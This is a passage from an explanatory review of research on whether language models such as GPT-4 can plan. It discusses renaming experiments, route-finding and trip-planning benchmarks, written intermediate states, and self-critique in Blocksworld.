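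### Does renaming always cause a collapse?

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) found a much smaller effect in another model. The study was designed to separate two reasons why a language model might find a problem hard: structural difficulty, measured by the length of the shortest plan, and how easily the model can interpret the names.

In one study, a decades-old planning technique estimated structural difficulty well without solving the problem. It counts the rounds of actions needed to achieve each unmet part of the goal, then adds up the counts. The counts assume delete relaxation, meaning that actions never make a true fact false. Across Blocksworld, Logistics and Mystery Blocksworld, the average rank correlation between this estimate and the length of the shortest plan was 0.93, where 1 would mean that both put the problems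 in the same order. Since the estimate ignores names, it can't predict any change in performance that comes from renaming.

Debnath and colleagues measured that change by giving 40 Blocksworld problems to Qwen 2.5-72B, a pure LLM from Alibaba. They wrote the problems in PDDL and replaced a growing share of the action and fact names with meaningless labels. They prompted the model to think step by step, without giving it a solved example. A program simulated each plan to check whether it was valid.

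| Share of names replaced | Valid plans out of 40 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 67.5% |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% |
| 100% | 16 | 40.0% |

Testing the same 40 problems at every level is better than comparing two separate sets. With so few problems, each rate is uncertain by about 15 percentage points, so the small rise at the end could easily be chance. The overall fall of 27.5 points is probably real. The model never declined to answer, and the researchers attribute the fall to a growing number of malformed and impossible actions.

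Qwen's score fell by about 40%, whereas GPT-4's fell by more than 95% when it had no example. Several differences between the two tests could explain this. Debnath and colleagues print short labels, such as "act1" and "pred7", which are easier to read and copy than 16-character strings. Their problems were also easier. Of the 126 Blocksworld problems short enough for their search program to solve, 80 had only two or three blocks, and in 15 the goal was already true at the start. The prompt they print for Mystery Blocksworld also still contains the comment "Blocks planning domain", which may have given the model a hint.

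A second test in the same paper used separately generated sets of 40 problems. Qwen 2.5-72B solved 30% with ordinary names and 35% with meaningless ones, a result that Debnath and colleagues say they can't explain. A smaller version of Qwen fell from 40% to zero, and Google's Gemma2-9B fell from 40% to 27.5%. Because the sets weren't renamed copies of each other, one may have contained easier problems. Qwen 2.5-72B's 30% is also far below the 67.5% it scored on ordinary names in the first test, so the choice of problems seems to matter at least as much as the names.

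These results weaken the renaming argument as a claim about language models in general. A model that still solves 40% of the problems when every name is meaningless must be using the stated rules to some extent, though many of these problems need only a few actions. The results don't explain GPT-4's much larger drop.

### A planner that knew only the words

A fine-tuned model's success at planning can depend completely on the names used in the problems. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) trained Qwen2-7B, a small pure LLM, on planning problems written in English, paired with their solutions. They used 4,000 problems from each of eight domains, including Blocksworld and Logistics, with plans of 3 to 16 actions. On new problems of similar length, the model produced valid plans 98.5% of the time in Blocksworld and every time in Logistics.

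When the researchers renamed the actions, facts and objects in these two domains, the model solved none of the 200 problems in either. It didn't even produce an executable plan, meaning one in which each action is possible at the point it is taken, whether or not the plan reaches the goal. It often repeated irrelevant actions from the domains it had trained on. Both scores stayed at zero with every additional training method the researchers tried, including reinforcement learning.

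The renamed Blocksworld prompts kept the original sentence structure and changed only the words, as in "I can only attack or feast one object at a time". A change in sentence structure therefore can't explain this result, although it complicates the result from GPT-4's English prompts.

Huang and colleagues also tested the model on two domains that were new to it but had meaningful names. In one, based on the Tower of Hanoi, none of its plans were valid but 35% were executable. So the model did better with a new puzzle in familiar words than with a puzzle it had practised thousands of times in unfamiliar words. If it had learned the structure of Blocksworld separately from the vocabulary, we would expect the opposite.

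The training may have encouraged this dependence on words. Every Blocksworld problem in the training set came with the same rules, so the model could learn to produce good plans without using them, and ignoring the rules would make it fail once the names changed. As far as is publicly known, GPT-4 had no such narrow training, so we can't infer from this model's score of zero how GPT-4 solved a third of the ordinary problems.

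## Do route-finding and scheduling tests agree?

In a route-finding test, the state is only a position, such as a room or a square on a grid, and the map determines which moves are possible. Researchers can invent a new map for each problem, so remembering text about blocks and towers doesn't help. GPT-4 almost always gets single steps right in these tests but often fails on routes of three steps or more. It also does badly at planning trips and meetings, where a plan has to satisfy many conditions at once, though some of those failures have little to do with looking ahead.

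### Finding a way through an imaginary building

In 2023, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues tested GPT-4 and several other models on graphs described in words (*Evaluating Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models with CogEval*). A graph is a set of places, or nodes, joined by links. Their procedure, CogEval, tests mental abilities in language models using many variations of each task and repeated runs. They adapted the tasks from experiments in which people saw images or videos, so GPT-4's training text is unlikely to have included the same questions.

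The simplest prompt describes six rooms. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which holds $10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which holds $50. The model has to say which room to enter first from the lobby to make the most money. Follow-up questions change the building. The table shows GPT-4's average scores over all the graphs, including this one.

| Condition | What changes | Best first room | GPT-4's score |
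|---|---|---|---|
| Best reward | Nothing | 2 | 58% |
| Changed reward | Room 5 now holds $100 | 1 | 67% |
| Changed links | Room 3 now leads to room 6, and room 4 to room 5 | 1 | 60% |
| Shortcut | A new room 7 leads straight to room 6 | 7 | 56% |
| Detour | New rooms 7 and 8 lead to room 6, and the usual door is blocked | 7 | 55% |

These scores are low for such small puzzles. Guessing would be right half the time with two doors to choose from, though less often on the bigger graphs. The shortcut question, about which room leads to the most money, is also badly worded because rooms 2 and 7 both lead to the same $50.

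Other questions asked for a route to a particular place. GPT-4 scored 99% when the goal was one step away, 82% at two steps and 55% at three. For routes of any length up to the longest in the graph, it scored 47%. (The caption for these figures calls them ARI scores, which measure how well two groupings match. That looks like a leftover from other work, because the paper's own analysis counts correct answers.)

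The type of graph affected performance more than the choice of model did. Three of the six graphs were simple. One had two separate lines of rooms, another was a branching tree, and the third was a longer version of the first with an element of chance. The other three had tight clusters of nodes with few links between clusters, and the models did far worse on these. Size alone doesn't explain the results, because the models often did worse on a graph with 15 nodes in three clusters than on one with 16 nodes in four better-connected clusters.

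Momennejad and colleagues suggest an explanation. The six-room prompt walks through both routes from start to finish, so a model can answer by retrieving a route it has just read and changing one step. For a clustered graph, the prompt gives only single links, and the model has to join them up itself. GPT-4 made three typical errors on these graphs:

- It used links that didn't exist.
- It went round in loops.
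- It gave a long route where a short one was available, sometimes even to a neighbouring node.

GPT-4 failed in all 30 runs at temperature 0 when asked to find the shortest route to a place in the next cluster. At higher temperatures, it succeeded at most 10% of the time. The 30 failures are weaker evidence than they seem, since answers at temperature 0 hardly vary. The models could list the linked pairs of places correctly when asked, so misreading the map doesn't explain why they invented links.

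### Can GPT-4 carry out a search when told how?

Yang and Tomar (2023), in *On the Planning, Search, and Memorization Capabilities of Large Language Models*, told GPT-4 which search method to use. Breadth-first search checks every place one step away, then every place two steps away, and so on. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before backing up. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route when links have different lengths. Yang and Tomar generated 20 random graphs at each of ten sizes, from 5 to 95 nodes, and counted an answer as correct if its route followed from the method.

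In the printed five-node example, GPT-4 found a correct route with all three methods. Its accuracy fell for every method as the number of nodes grew.

GPT-4's five-node success is close to the inefficient kind of planning that Lin thinks larger systems built on language models could do. Dijkstra's algorithm compares alternative routes by their total cost, so a model that carries it out correctly in writing has done model-based planning, at least on the page. However, the best route in the example has only two steps, and GPT-4 didn't have to come up with the idea of searching.

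Yang and Tomar also tested plans of different lengths. GPT-4 wrote formal descriptions of 100 tasks, including everyday activities and board games, and then tried to solve them. The researchers counted its plan as correct only if it was identical to Fast Downward's.

| Length of Fast Downward's plan | Correct plans from GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| 3 actions or fewer | 68 of 68 |
| 4 to 6 actions | 8 of 10 |
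| 6 to 8 actions | 4 of 7 |
| 8 actions or more | 3 of 15 |

(The ranges overlap in the original.) A perfect score on 68 short tasks is impressive, but some of them require only common knowledge. For example, the plan for crossing a road at a traffic light was to wait for green and then cross. The drop for longer plans is probably exaggerated, because long problems tend to have more than one valid plan and GPT-4 got credit only for the expected one.

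### Routes on small and large grids

A position on a grid is two numbers, and there are only four possible moves. In *Can Large Language Models be Good Path Planners?*, Aghzal, Plaku and Yao (2023) gave GPT-4 a written description of a 6×6 grid with one to five blocked squares. When it had to write the route directly, after seeing 5 to 15 solved examples, it reached the goal 50% to 54% of the time.

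These routes were short. On an empty 6×6 grid, the average distance between two different random squares is four moves. Most squares were also free, so a route-finder could often succeed while ignoring the obstacles. If the squares are placed at random, a calculation shows that one that always goes the full distance sideways and then the full distance up or down would arrive about 74% of the time, well above GPT-4's score.

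GPT-4 reached 76% when prompted to write its new position after every move. All its remaining failures came from obstacles, as we'd expect from a model that tracks its position well but mostly ignores what is in the way. On grids with four or five obstacles it scored 67%, and the route-finder that ignores obstacles would also score about 67%. The match could be a coincidence, but a score of 76% on this test doesn't require looking ahead.

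GPT-4 reached the goal 96% of the time when it got warnings just before hitting an obstacle and had up to three attempts. The researchers note that it planned only a few steps at a time and often had to change course.

A follow-up, *Look Further Ahead* (Aghzal, Plaku and Yao, 2024), tested GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, on 25×25 grids. Some grids had large rectangular obstacles. Others were mazes, made of either nested squares with one opening each or rows of walls that forced a zigzag. The correct routes ranged from 2 moves to 45 on the grids with rectangular obstacles, 75 in the square mazes and 100 in the zigzag mazes.

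The researchers described each map in three ways:

- A list of every blocked square took between about 14,000 and 21,000 tokens on average.
- A short Python program that places the obstacles took about 2,000 to 4,300 tokens.
- A grid of digits, with 1 for an obstacle, took about 3,400 tokens.

GPT-4 generally did best with the program and worst with the grid of digits, although people would probably find the grid easiest to use. So the same route could be easier or harder depending on how the prompt described the maze. A position on these maps is as simple as one on a 6×6 grid, but the map, which determines where each move leads, is far more complicated.

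Success rates fell as routes got longer with every prompting method, and fell fastest in the zigzag mazes, where the route turns often. GPT-4 almost never found the shortest route. In one case, the correct answer was "right, up", but GPT-4 went down three squares, back up three and then right. As printed, this route ends one square short of the goal. The limit of 200 tokens per answer left little room for reasoning and may have cut off some of the longer routes.

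GPT-4 did better on long routes, especially around the rectangular obstacles, when the researchers cut the correct route into pieces of at most five moves and asked it to solve each piece. This removed much of the planning, because the end points of the pieces already traced out the solution. Even so, when GPT-4 failed, its last legal position was on average between 5.6 and 8.9 moves from the end of the piece, so it had often moved away from the goal.

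### Why a score of 44.97% isn't a success rate

*GameTraversalBenchmark* (Nasir, James and Togelius, 2024) tested route-finding on 150 maps that language models had designed for simple computer games. The prompt showed each map as rows of characters, and the model being tested had to visit a series of targets, usually three to eight. It wrote the moves for one target at a time, starting each leg from wherever the last one had ended.

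GPT-4-Turbo had the best score of any pure LLM, 44.97%, but it landed exactly on the target only 19.2% of the time. The main score also gives credit for getting close. Each leg earns a reward that depends on the final distance from the target, minus one point for every move and every mistake in the output. The total is then rescaled so that the worst possible result is 0 and the best is 100. Ignoring mistakes and assuming a route of the ideal length, a leg with reward *r* scores

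100 × (*r* + 100) / 300.

| Final distance from target | Reward | Score if every leg ended there |
|---|---|---|
| On the target | 200 | 100 |
| 1 square | 100 | 67 |
| 2–3 squares | 50 | 50 |
| 3–5 squares | 25 | 42 |
| 5–8 squares | −50 | 17 |
| 8 squares or more | −100 | 0 |

A program that always stopped one square short of its target would score about 67. The reasoning model o1 scored 67.84 in a single run, but it reached half of its targets.

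Nasir and colleagues also tested a program that was given the distance to the target and made that many random moves. It scored 18.02 but reached fewer than 1% of its targets. GPT-4-Turbo clearly did better than guessing, while GPT-3.5 scored 14.34, below the random program.

Nasir and colleagues argue that a model has to plan each move to produce a correct route. However, on open ground a model can earn a lot of partial credit by following a fixed rule of moving towards the target. The maps were also drawn in characters, a format similar to the one GPT-4 did worst with on the large grids, so some of its failures may come from misreading the map.

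### Planning a trip

Planning a trip requires keeping track of the date, the money spent so far and the nights booked, as well as the traveller's position. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can plan a trip of three, five or seven days with transport, meals, attractions and accommodation. A plan passes only if it meets all the traveller's requirements and eight common-sense rules, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice.

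GPT-4-Turbo passed 0.6% of 1,000 test problems when it had to look up flights, hotels and restaurants itself. When the researchers chose the destinations and supplied the information, it passed 4.4%. Success fell as the requests became more demanding.

| Difficulty | The traveller's requirements | GPT-4 looks up the information | Information supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A budget, for one person | 1.1% | 8.0% |
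| Medium | A budget and one more, for a group | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Hard | Three from a longer list | 0.3% | 2.2% |

GPT-4 had trouble gathering information. On the easy requests, only 37% of its plans kept to facts in the database when it did its own searching, compared with 76% when it was given everything it needed. But poor searching can't be the main reason for the low scores, because more than 95% of plans failed even with the information supplied. Failure to produce a plan wasn't the main reason either, since GPT-4 delivered one 93% of the time when it did its own searching and every time when it was given the information.

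The results for each rule show more clearly what went wrong. With the information supplied, GPT-4 chose a sensible order of cities in at least 99% of plans. It stayed within budget in only 25% to 37%, depending on difficulty, and met hotels' minimum stays in 29% to 37%. Both of these rules depend on the whole trip, so they come closest to testing whether a model considers the later effects of a choice. Other errors were simpler, such as giving the same flight number for outward and return journeys.

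The scoring is also very strict, because a plan must follow all eight common-sense rules to pass. GPT-4 followed about 81% of these rules. If it followed each one independently at that rate, it would follow all eight in about 18% of plans. The actual figure was 15%. Plans could fail for breaking these rules even though the prompt didn't state them.

Xie and colleagues paid 20 graduate students to write the reference plans, which took about 12 minutes each. They kept only plans that met every condition and did not measure how often people succeed. They also made the problems harder by resetting each budget to match the cost of the student's plan. A simple program that always chose the cheapest option solved none of the problems, although it met more of the travellers' stated requirements than GPT-4 did.

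### Ordering cities and arranging meetings

*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) removed the need to gather information by putting all the flight connections, travel times or calendars in the prompt. Each prompt also included five solved examples that showed the model how to write its answer. GPT-4-Turbo solved 31.1% of the trip problems, 47.0% of the meeting problems and 41.2% of the calendar problems.

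In one trip problem, a traveller has 14 days to spend four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik, with travel days counting for both cities. The only direct flights are between London and each of the other two, so London has to come second. The traveller also has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. Starting in Bucharest would mean leaving on day 5, so the only solution is Reykjavik, London, Bucharest.

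GPT-4 and the four other models in the study all scored below 5% on route problems with ten cities, which can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. With three cities there are only six possible orders, so a random guess would be right one time in six. In the meeting problems, where the aim is to see as many friends as possible in one day, with travel between them, all the models scored below 10% once there were more than eight friends to meet.

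The calendar problems are different because they require only one decision. In one example, two people need a half-hour meeting on Monday at the earliest time both are free. GPT-4 could solve it by going through the day until it found a gap in both calendars, without working out where a series of actions would lead. GPT-4 still failed most of the calendar problems, though its accuracy fell less sharply as the researchers added people or days. These failures show that GPT-4 makes mistakes with several constraints even when it doesn't have to plan ahead.

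GPT-4o, a newer model, did about as well as GPT-4-Turbo on meetings and calendars but solved only 3.7% of the trip problems. Zheng and colleagues found that it struggled to respect the flight connections and dates. Such a large gap between similar models suggests that the trip scores depend heavily on how well a model handles this kind of prompt, which is another reason for caution about them.

### How do the results compare?

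The table shows the most informative score from each test. The chance scores for the small grids, trips and calendars are calculated from the design of the problems. A dash means there is no suitable comparison.

| Task | State | Steps | Model | Score | Chance or human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route in a described graph (Momennejad and colleagues) | Current node | 1; 2; 3 | GPT-4 | 99%; 82%; 55% | – |
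| Plans for 100 tasks (Yang and Tomar) | Facts about the task | Up to 3; 8 or more | GPT-4 | 100%; 20% | – |
| Route on a 6×6 grid (Aghzal and colleagues) | Current square | About 4 on average | GPT-4 | 50–54% | About 74% for a rule that ignores obstacles |
| Route on a 25×25 grid (Aghzal and colleagues) | Current square | 2 to 100 | GPT-4-Turbo | Falls with length | – |
| Targets on a game map (Nasir and colleagues) | Current square | Varies by target | GPT-4-Turbo | 19.2% reached exactly | 0.9% for random moves |
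| Full travel plan (Xie and colleagues) | Place, date, spending, bookings | 3 to 7 days | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.4% with information supplied | 0% for always choosing the cheapest option; no human score |
| Order of cities (Zheng and colleagues) | City and date | 3 to 10 cities | GPT-4-Turbo | 31.1% | 1 in 6 for 3 cities; 1 in 3.6 million for 10 |
| Several meetings in a day (Zheng and colleagues) | Place, time, friends met | Up to 10 meetings | GPT-4-Turbo | 47.0% | – |
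| One meeting time (Zheng and colleagues) | Everyone's calendar | 1 | GPT-4-Turbo | 41.2% | About 1 in 16 for a half-hour meeting on one day |

The graph results support Lin's claim most directly. The state to track is the name of one node, and the prompt contains every link, yet GPT-4 gets only about half of the three-step routes right. In the large grids, short and long routes came from the same maps, so map size can't explain why the longer routes were harder. However, the solved examples in the prompt covered only short routes, which may explain some of the difference. In the trip problems, each extra city also adds conditions and lengthens the prompt, so we can't tell how much of the drop in performance comes from the extra steps.

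GPT-4 did best on routes of one or two steps, which is consistent with the claim. A one-step route only requires finding the right link in the prompt. A two-step route requires joining two links, which GPT-4 did 82% of the time, though some prompts already contained the whole route. At eight steps or more, the only clear successes in these tests are three of Yang and Tomar's longest tasks and the long grid routes that GPT-4 completed.

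## Does writing out the intermediate states help?

When GPT-4 writes only a plan, the text contains the starting state and the actions so far, but not the current state. To choose the sixth action in the three-block example, the model has to work out where every block is now and hold the answer in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads. If it writes down the state after each action, it can read the current state from the text. It then has to apply the transition function only once per action, reading *s*, picking *a* and writing T(*s*, *a*).

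Writing out the intermediate states should help more when each state is short. In *Can LLM-based models do model-based planning?*, Lin suspects that the length of the written state is the bottleneck. Blocksworld states are short when there are only a few blocks, so writing them out should help GPT-4 a lot if it fails mainly because it loses track of the blocks. But writing out the states along a single plan doesn't compare that plan with alternatives.

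### GPT-4's scores with written states

Valmeekam and colleagues tried this on PlanBench. In their prompt, they gave GPT-4 one solved example that listed, for each action, the state before it, the reason it was possible and the state after it. They then explained what makes a plan correct and told GPT-4 to annotate its own plan in the same way.

With ordinary names, writing out the intermediate states raised GPT-4's score only from 206 to 214 out of 600, which could easily be chance. With misleading names, the score rose from 26 to 54, too large a change to put down to chance, but GPT-4 still failed 91% of the time.

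Writing out the states helped GPT-4 solve 28 more problems with the misleading names, but only 8 more with the ordinary ones. The low starting score with the misleading names makes the relative gain look larger, but wouldn't by itself explain the larger absolute gain. A likelier reason is that familiar words already convey much of the information that the annotations add. Anyone who has read about stacking knows that a block with something on top of it can't be picked up, but the word "overcome" gives no such clue, so the model has to get the effects from the rules. Writing the state first could also prevent mistakes like the one described earlier, where GPT-4 tried to pick up a block from the table when it was on another block.

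The annotated example also shows how the renamed rules apply, so GPT-4 may have gained from reading the example rather than from writing out its own states. A prompt that included the annotated example but asked only for the plan, without the states, would separate the two effects.

### Teaching GPT-4 a procedure

In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could learn a method from worked examples and apply it to bigger problems, using five prompts that ranged from very general to very specific. The table shows GPT-4's results. The "plain prompt" column gives its score on the same problems without the reasoning. The plain prompts included ordinary solved examples in every row but the first.

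| What the prompt asked for or taught | Intended problems | Plain prompt | With reasoning | With reasoning, on the 261 stacking problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | Any | 9/270 (3%) | 12/270 (4%) | 5% |
| Write the state before and after each action | Any in PDDL | 20/270 (7%) | 12/270 (4%) | 7% |
| Put every block on the table, then build upwards | Any in Blocksworld | 20/270 (7%) | 78/270 (29%) | 51% |
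| Build one stack from blocks on the table | Stacking only | 23/261 (9%) | 155/261 (59%) | 59% |
| Build one stack in alphabetical order | Alphabetical stacks only | 1/17 (6%) | 16/17 (94%) | – |

The stacking problems are much simpler than those in PlanBench. Every block starts on the table, and the goal is a single stack of 3 to 20 blocks, so the model never has to unstack any. GPT-4 still solved only 4% of them without examples or reasoning, presumably because the stacks were so tall.

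The second prompt comes closest to testing written states alone, and it didn't help GPT-4. It cut the score of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from 11% to 1%. One reason may be that the states don't stay compact as the stack grows. The prompt spells out every fact, such as which blocks are clear and which are on the table, before and after each action. That comes to 42 facts for a stack of three blocks and more than 2,300 for a stack of 20, and one error can ruin the plan. This fits Lin's suggestion about compact states, but testing it would require a shorter notation.

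The prompts that worked best gave GPT-4 a fixed rule. The stacking prompts hardly mention the state at all.

### What does the stacking rule require?

Suppose that five blocks are on the table and the goal is to have D on B, A on E, C on A and B on C. The prompt's procedure goes as follows:

1. Find the base, the block that has something on top of it in the goal but isn't itself on anything. D, A, C and B each have to go on another block, so the base is E.
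2. Look through the goal for the block that goes on E. It is A, so pick up A and stack it on E.
3. Look for the block that goes on A. It is C, so pick up C and stack it on A.
4. Look for the block that goes on C. It is B, so pick up B and stack it on C.
5. Look for the block that goes on B. It is D, so pick up D and stack it on B.
6. Nothing goes on D, so stop and write out the eight actions.

The order matters because someone who followed the goal as written would start by putting D on B, and could then no longer pick up B. Following the rule gives the right order without having to predict that problem. It takes one search through the list for each block, and a stack of *n* blocks takes 2(*n* − 1) actions, which is 38 for the tallest stacks. The alphabetical version doesn't even require searching, because the blocks are stacked in reverse alphabetical order. In the answer that Stechly and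 colleagues print, GPT-4 stacks C on D, then B on C, then A on B.

### How far did GPT-4 get beyond the examples?

The examples in the stacking prompt had two or three blocks each. Stechly and colleagues report that accuracy falls drastically as the stacks get taller and that the method doesn't generalise "beyond a handful of blocks". They conclude that the models match patterns in the prompt instead of learning a general procedure from it.

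GPT-4's total suggests that it got further than this. Three blocks can be ordered in only six ways, and those six problems plus 15 of each size from 4 to 20 blocks would make exactly 261, the number in the set. If the set was made up that way, at most 51 problems had six blocks or fewer, so at least 104 of the 155 that GPT-4 solved had seven or more. A model that solved every problem up to some height and none above it would have to reach 13 blocks, or 24 actions, to score this well. GPT-4's score is well beyond what copying a three-block example would achieve, though a reliable procedure would do better.

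The same goes for the researchers' statement that only the most specific prompt keeps the score on stacking problems near 59%. With the more general rule, which also covers taking stacks apart, GPT-4 scored 51%, and Claude 3 Opus scored 37%, compared with 25% with the specific rule. GPT-4 seems able to follow a rule that someone else has worked out, with an error rate that matters more as the problem grows. This doesn't count against Lin's claim, because neither rule requires comparing possible futures.

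Small errors that add up could explain failures on tall stacks. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time would get 38 steps in a row right only 46% of the time. Stechly and colleagues tested this explanation with nested arithmetic problems on single digits, such as 3 / (9 − (5 + 1)), in which every intermediate result is also a single digit. Only 118 single steps are possible, and every model they tried got all of them right. Yet GPT-4-Turbo solved only about half of the full problems, which had up to 29 operations, when its prompt contained worked reasoning. Since the models could execute each step, the researchers conclude that they had failed to learn the procedure.

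I'd expect the argument to work only if doing a sum were the whole step.

In a long expression, the model also has to find the innermost brackets and copy everything else correctly. The 118 short sums don't test either step, so errors in those steps could still accumulate.

### Training a model to write a map first

A different kind of chain of thought gave much better results on grids. In *How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B, a small pure LLM from Meta, on 50,000 grids of up to 10×10 squares. They tested it on 3,000 grids of up to 20×20. Each grid had exactly one valid path past its walls and pits, and the model had to give the whole path at once.

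In the best version, the model first wrote a map, using breadth-first search backwards from the goal. It listed the goal's neighbouring squares in all four directions, then the neighbours of those it could reach, and so on until it came to the start. Then it traced the path through the map and wrote the answer.

| What the model wrote before its answer | Correct paths |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.0% |
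| Only the squares on the correct path | 26.5% |
| A map of legal moves only, then the path | 27.7% |
| A full map, without tracing the path | 42.3% or less |
| A full map, then the path | 76.5% |

(All the maps here start from the goal. The best map that started from the other end reached 61.8%.)

Going by how the researchers chose the sizes, about 22% of the test grids were no bigger than the training grids, so a model could score 19% without solving any larger grids. The model with the full map must have solved at least about 70% of the larger grids, even if it solved every small one.

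As in Blocksworld, writing out the states along one path helped little here. The large gain came when the model also wrote out the alternatives, including moves into walls. That makes sense if the model has to write down a candidate square before it can reliably judge that square. By the definition used here, the trained model does model-based planning in its written output, though with very compact states.

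Prompting didn't produce the same behaviour. Kim and colleagues gave other models up to four examples of the map and tested them on 100 grids. GPT-4o solved none, the larger Llama-3-70B solved at most one, and even the reasoning model o1 solved at most ten.

### Letting a model check its own plans

The highest Blocksworld scores came from a method in which the model writes out states to check a finished plan. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had a model write a plan and then go through it action by action, stating each action's preconditions, checking them and writing the resulting state. If the model judged the plan wrong, it tried again with the failed plan and the criticism in its prompt, up to ten times. No outside program told it whether a plan was valid.

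The researchers used October 2024 versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2 27B. They don't classify the models, but as far as is publicly known, all four count as pure LLMs because none is a reasoning model like o1. However, the models are newer than GPT-4, and in most of the tests they were given 16 solved examples in PDDL, while GPT-4 was given at most one.

| Model | Format | Solved examples | Method | Ordinary names | Misleading names |
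|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | English | 1 | Plan only | 34.3% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4 | English | 1 | States written | 35.7% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4 | PDDL | 1 | Plan only | 12.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | English | 1 | Plan only | 18.5% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | PDDL | 1 | Plan only | 40.3% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | PDDL | 16 | Plan only | 49.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | PDDL | 16 | Self-critique with voting | 89.3% | 37.8% |
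| GPT-4o | PDDL | 16 | Plan only | 42.8% | – |
| GPT-4o | PDDL | 16 | Self-critique | 64.2% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | PDDL | 16 | Plan only | 68.0% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | PDDL | 16 | Self-critique | 89.5% | – |

Comparing GPT-4's 34% with Gemini's 89% exaggerates the difference between the models. With one example in English, Gemini did worse than GPT-4 and reached at most 30% with self-critique. The scores for misleading names aren't strictly comparable either, because Bohnet and colleagues describe replacing only some of the words in their version. Gemma's Blocksworld score didn't improve with self-critique.

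Self-critique raised Gemini's score from 56% to 80% on Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks, and writing out the states was essential to that gain. When the prompt left out the rules of Blocksworld and the instructions for checking each action, and asked only for a general step-by-step check, the score rose only to 57.5%.

In one printed trace of the method, the model's first plan has twelve actions and fails at the ninth, where it tries to pick up a block with another on top. The check finds this error but also wrongly claims that the block isn't on the table. The second plan fails at the ninth action too. The third reaches the goal after six actions. Although the model wrote out every state, it doesn't stop there, and the plan fails at the seventh action, where it tries to move a block that is already in place.

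In the last check in the trace, the model approves a valid plan of eight actions, two of which only lift that same block and put it back. But the final answer printed is the faulty first plan again. Either the paper contains a misprint or the model checked a plan it hadn't proposed. The second is plausible, since approving faulty plans was the most common error in the checks.

### Did earlier prompts miss an ability?

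In the grid study, the model gained the ability through training. The same model did badly when trained to give only the path, and much larger models barely improved when given a few examples of the map. In the stacking tests, GPT-4 only had to follow a rule that the researchers supplied.

The self-critique results are the strongest evidence that earlier prompts failed to reveal an ability. Gemini had the same 16 solved examples before and after the critique, so they can't explain the rise from 56% to 80%. In that test, the checking prompt contained no solved examples and no strategy for Blocksworld, only the rules and an instruction to apply them one action at a time. Gemini could evidently predict the effects of actions well enough to reject many bad plans and find better ones, an ability that asking for a single plan didn't reveal. Proposing plans, simulating them and discarding the failures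 is a slow form of search, close to the inefficient planning that Lin thinks plausible. An outside program controlled when Gemini checked a plan and when it tried again, so the model didn't organise the search alone.

It is less clear that GPT-4 had the same ability. Bohnet and colleagues cite an earlier test in which criticizing its own plans raised GPT-4's score from 40% to 55% with ordinary names but lowered it from 4% to zero with misleading ones. They didn't try their own prompt on GPT-4. The closest evidence is GPT-4o's rise from 43% to 64%, which suggests that GPT-4 might have solved more of the ordinary problems if it had checked its plans this way and tried again.

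## Which part fails: predicting, searching or checking?

A planner has to predict what each action does, search among possible sequences of actions and check whether the result meets the goal. A failure in any of these produces bad plans, so we can't tell from GPT-4's low scores alone which part failed. Some researchers have tested the parts separately, while others have given one part to an ordinary program and left the rest to GPT-4.

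### Can GPT-4 predict what an action does?

PlanBench includes tasks in which the model doesn't have to find a plan from scratch. Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 600 Blocksworld problems for each task, with one solved example in the prompt, or three when the task was to check a plan.

| Test | What GPT-4 had to give | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A valid plan | 206 (34.3%) |
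| Predicting the result | The full state after a given sequence of actions | 191 (31.8%) |
| Checking a plan | Whether a plan is valid and, if not, what is wrong with it | 352 (58.7%) |
| Replanning | A new plan after an accident partway through the old one | 289 (48.2%) |
| Reordered goal | A plan for the example problem itself, with the parts of its goal in a different order | 461 (76.8%) |

GPT-4 found valid plans slightly more often than it correctly predicted where a sequence of actions would lead. A model-based planner should be better at predicting than at planning, because it has to predict the outcomes of the plans it rejects as well as the one it chooses.

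However, the prediction test is stricter than planning in one respect. Leaving out a single fact, such as that some block is clear, makes the whole answer wrong, while a planner needs only the facts that affect later actions or the goal. GPT-4 may also have been fairly good at single actions, since a model that updates the state correctly 83% of the time would get only about a third of six-action sequences right.

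Accumulating errors should hurt long plans most, but Valmeekam and colleagues note that GPT-4 didn't necessarily do better on problems with shorter plans. Something else must have contributed to its failures. The test with the reordered goal suggests that some were simple mistakes, since GPT-4 failed 23% of the time even though it could have copied the correct plan from the prompt.

Replanning is a weaker test of looking ahead than it seems, because the problems can be solved without search. The prompt gave GPT-4 a plan for the new problem and then described an accident that left the block in the hand on top of another block. Taking the block off again always restores the state before the accident, and the old plan can then continue. GPT-4 failed on more than half of these problems, and it could have solved the rest this way.

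In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on text games whose states are much more complicated than the short ones in Blocksworld. Each state lists the objects in the game and their properties. GPT-4 had to predict the state after a single action in tasks such as washing clothes. Wang and colleagues concluded that it was still an unreliable simulator.

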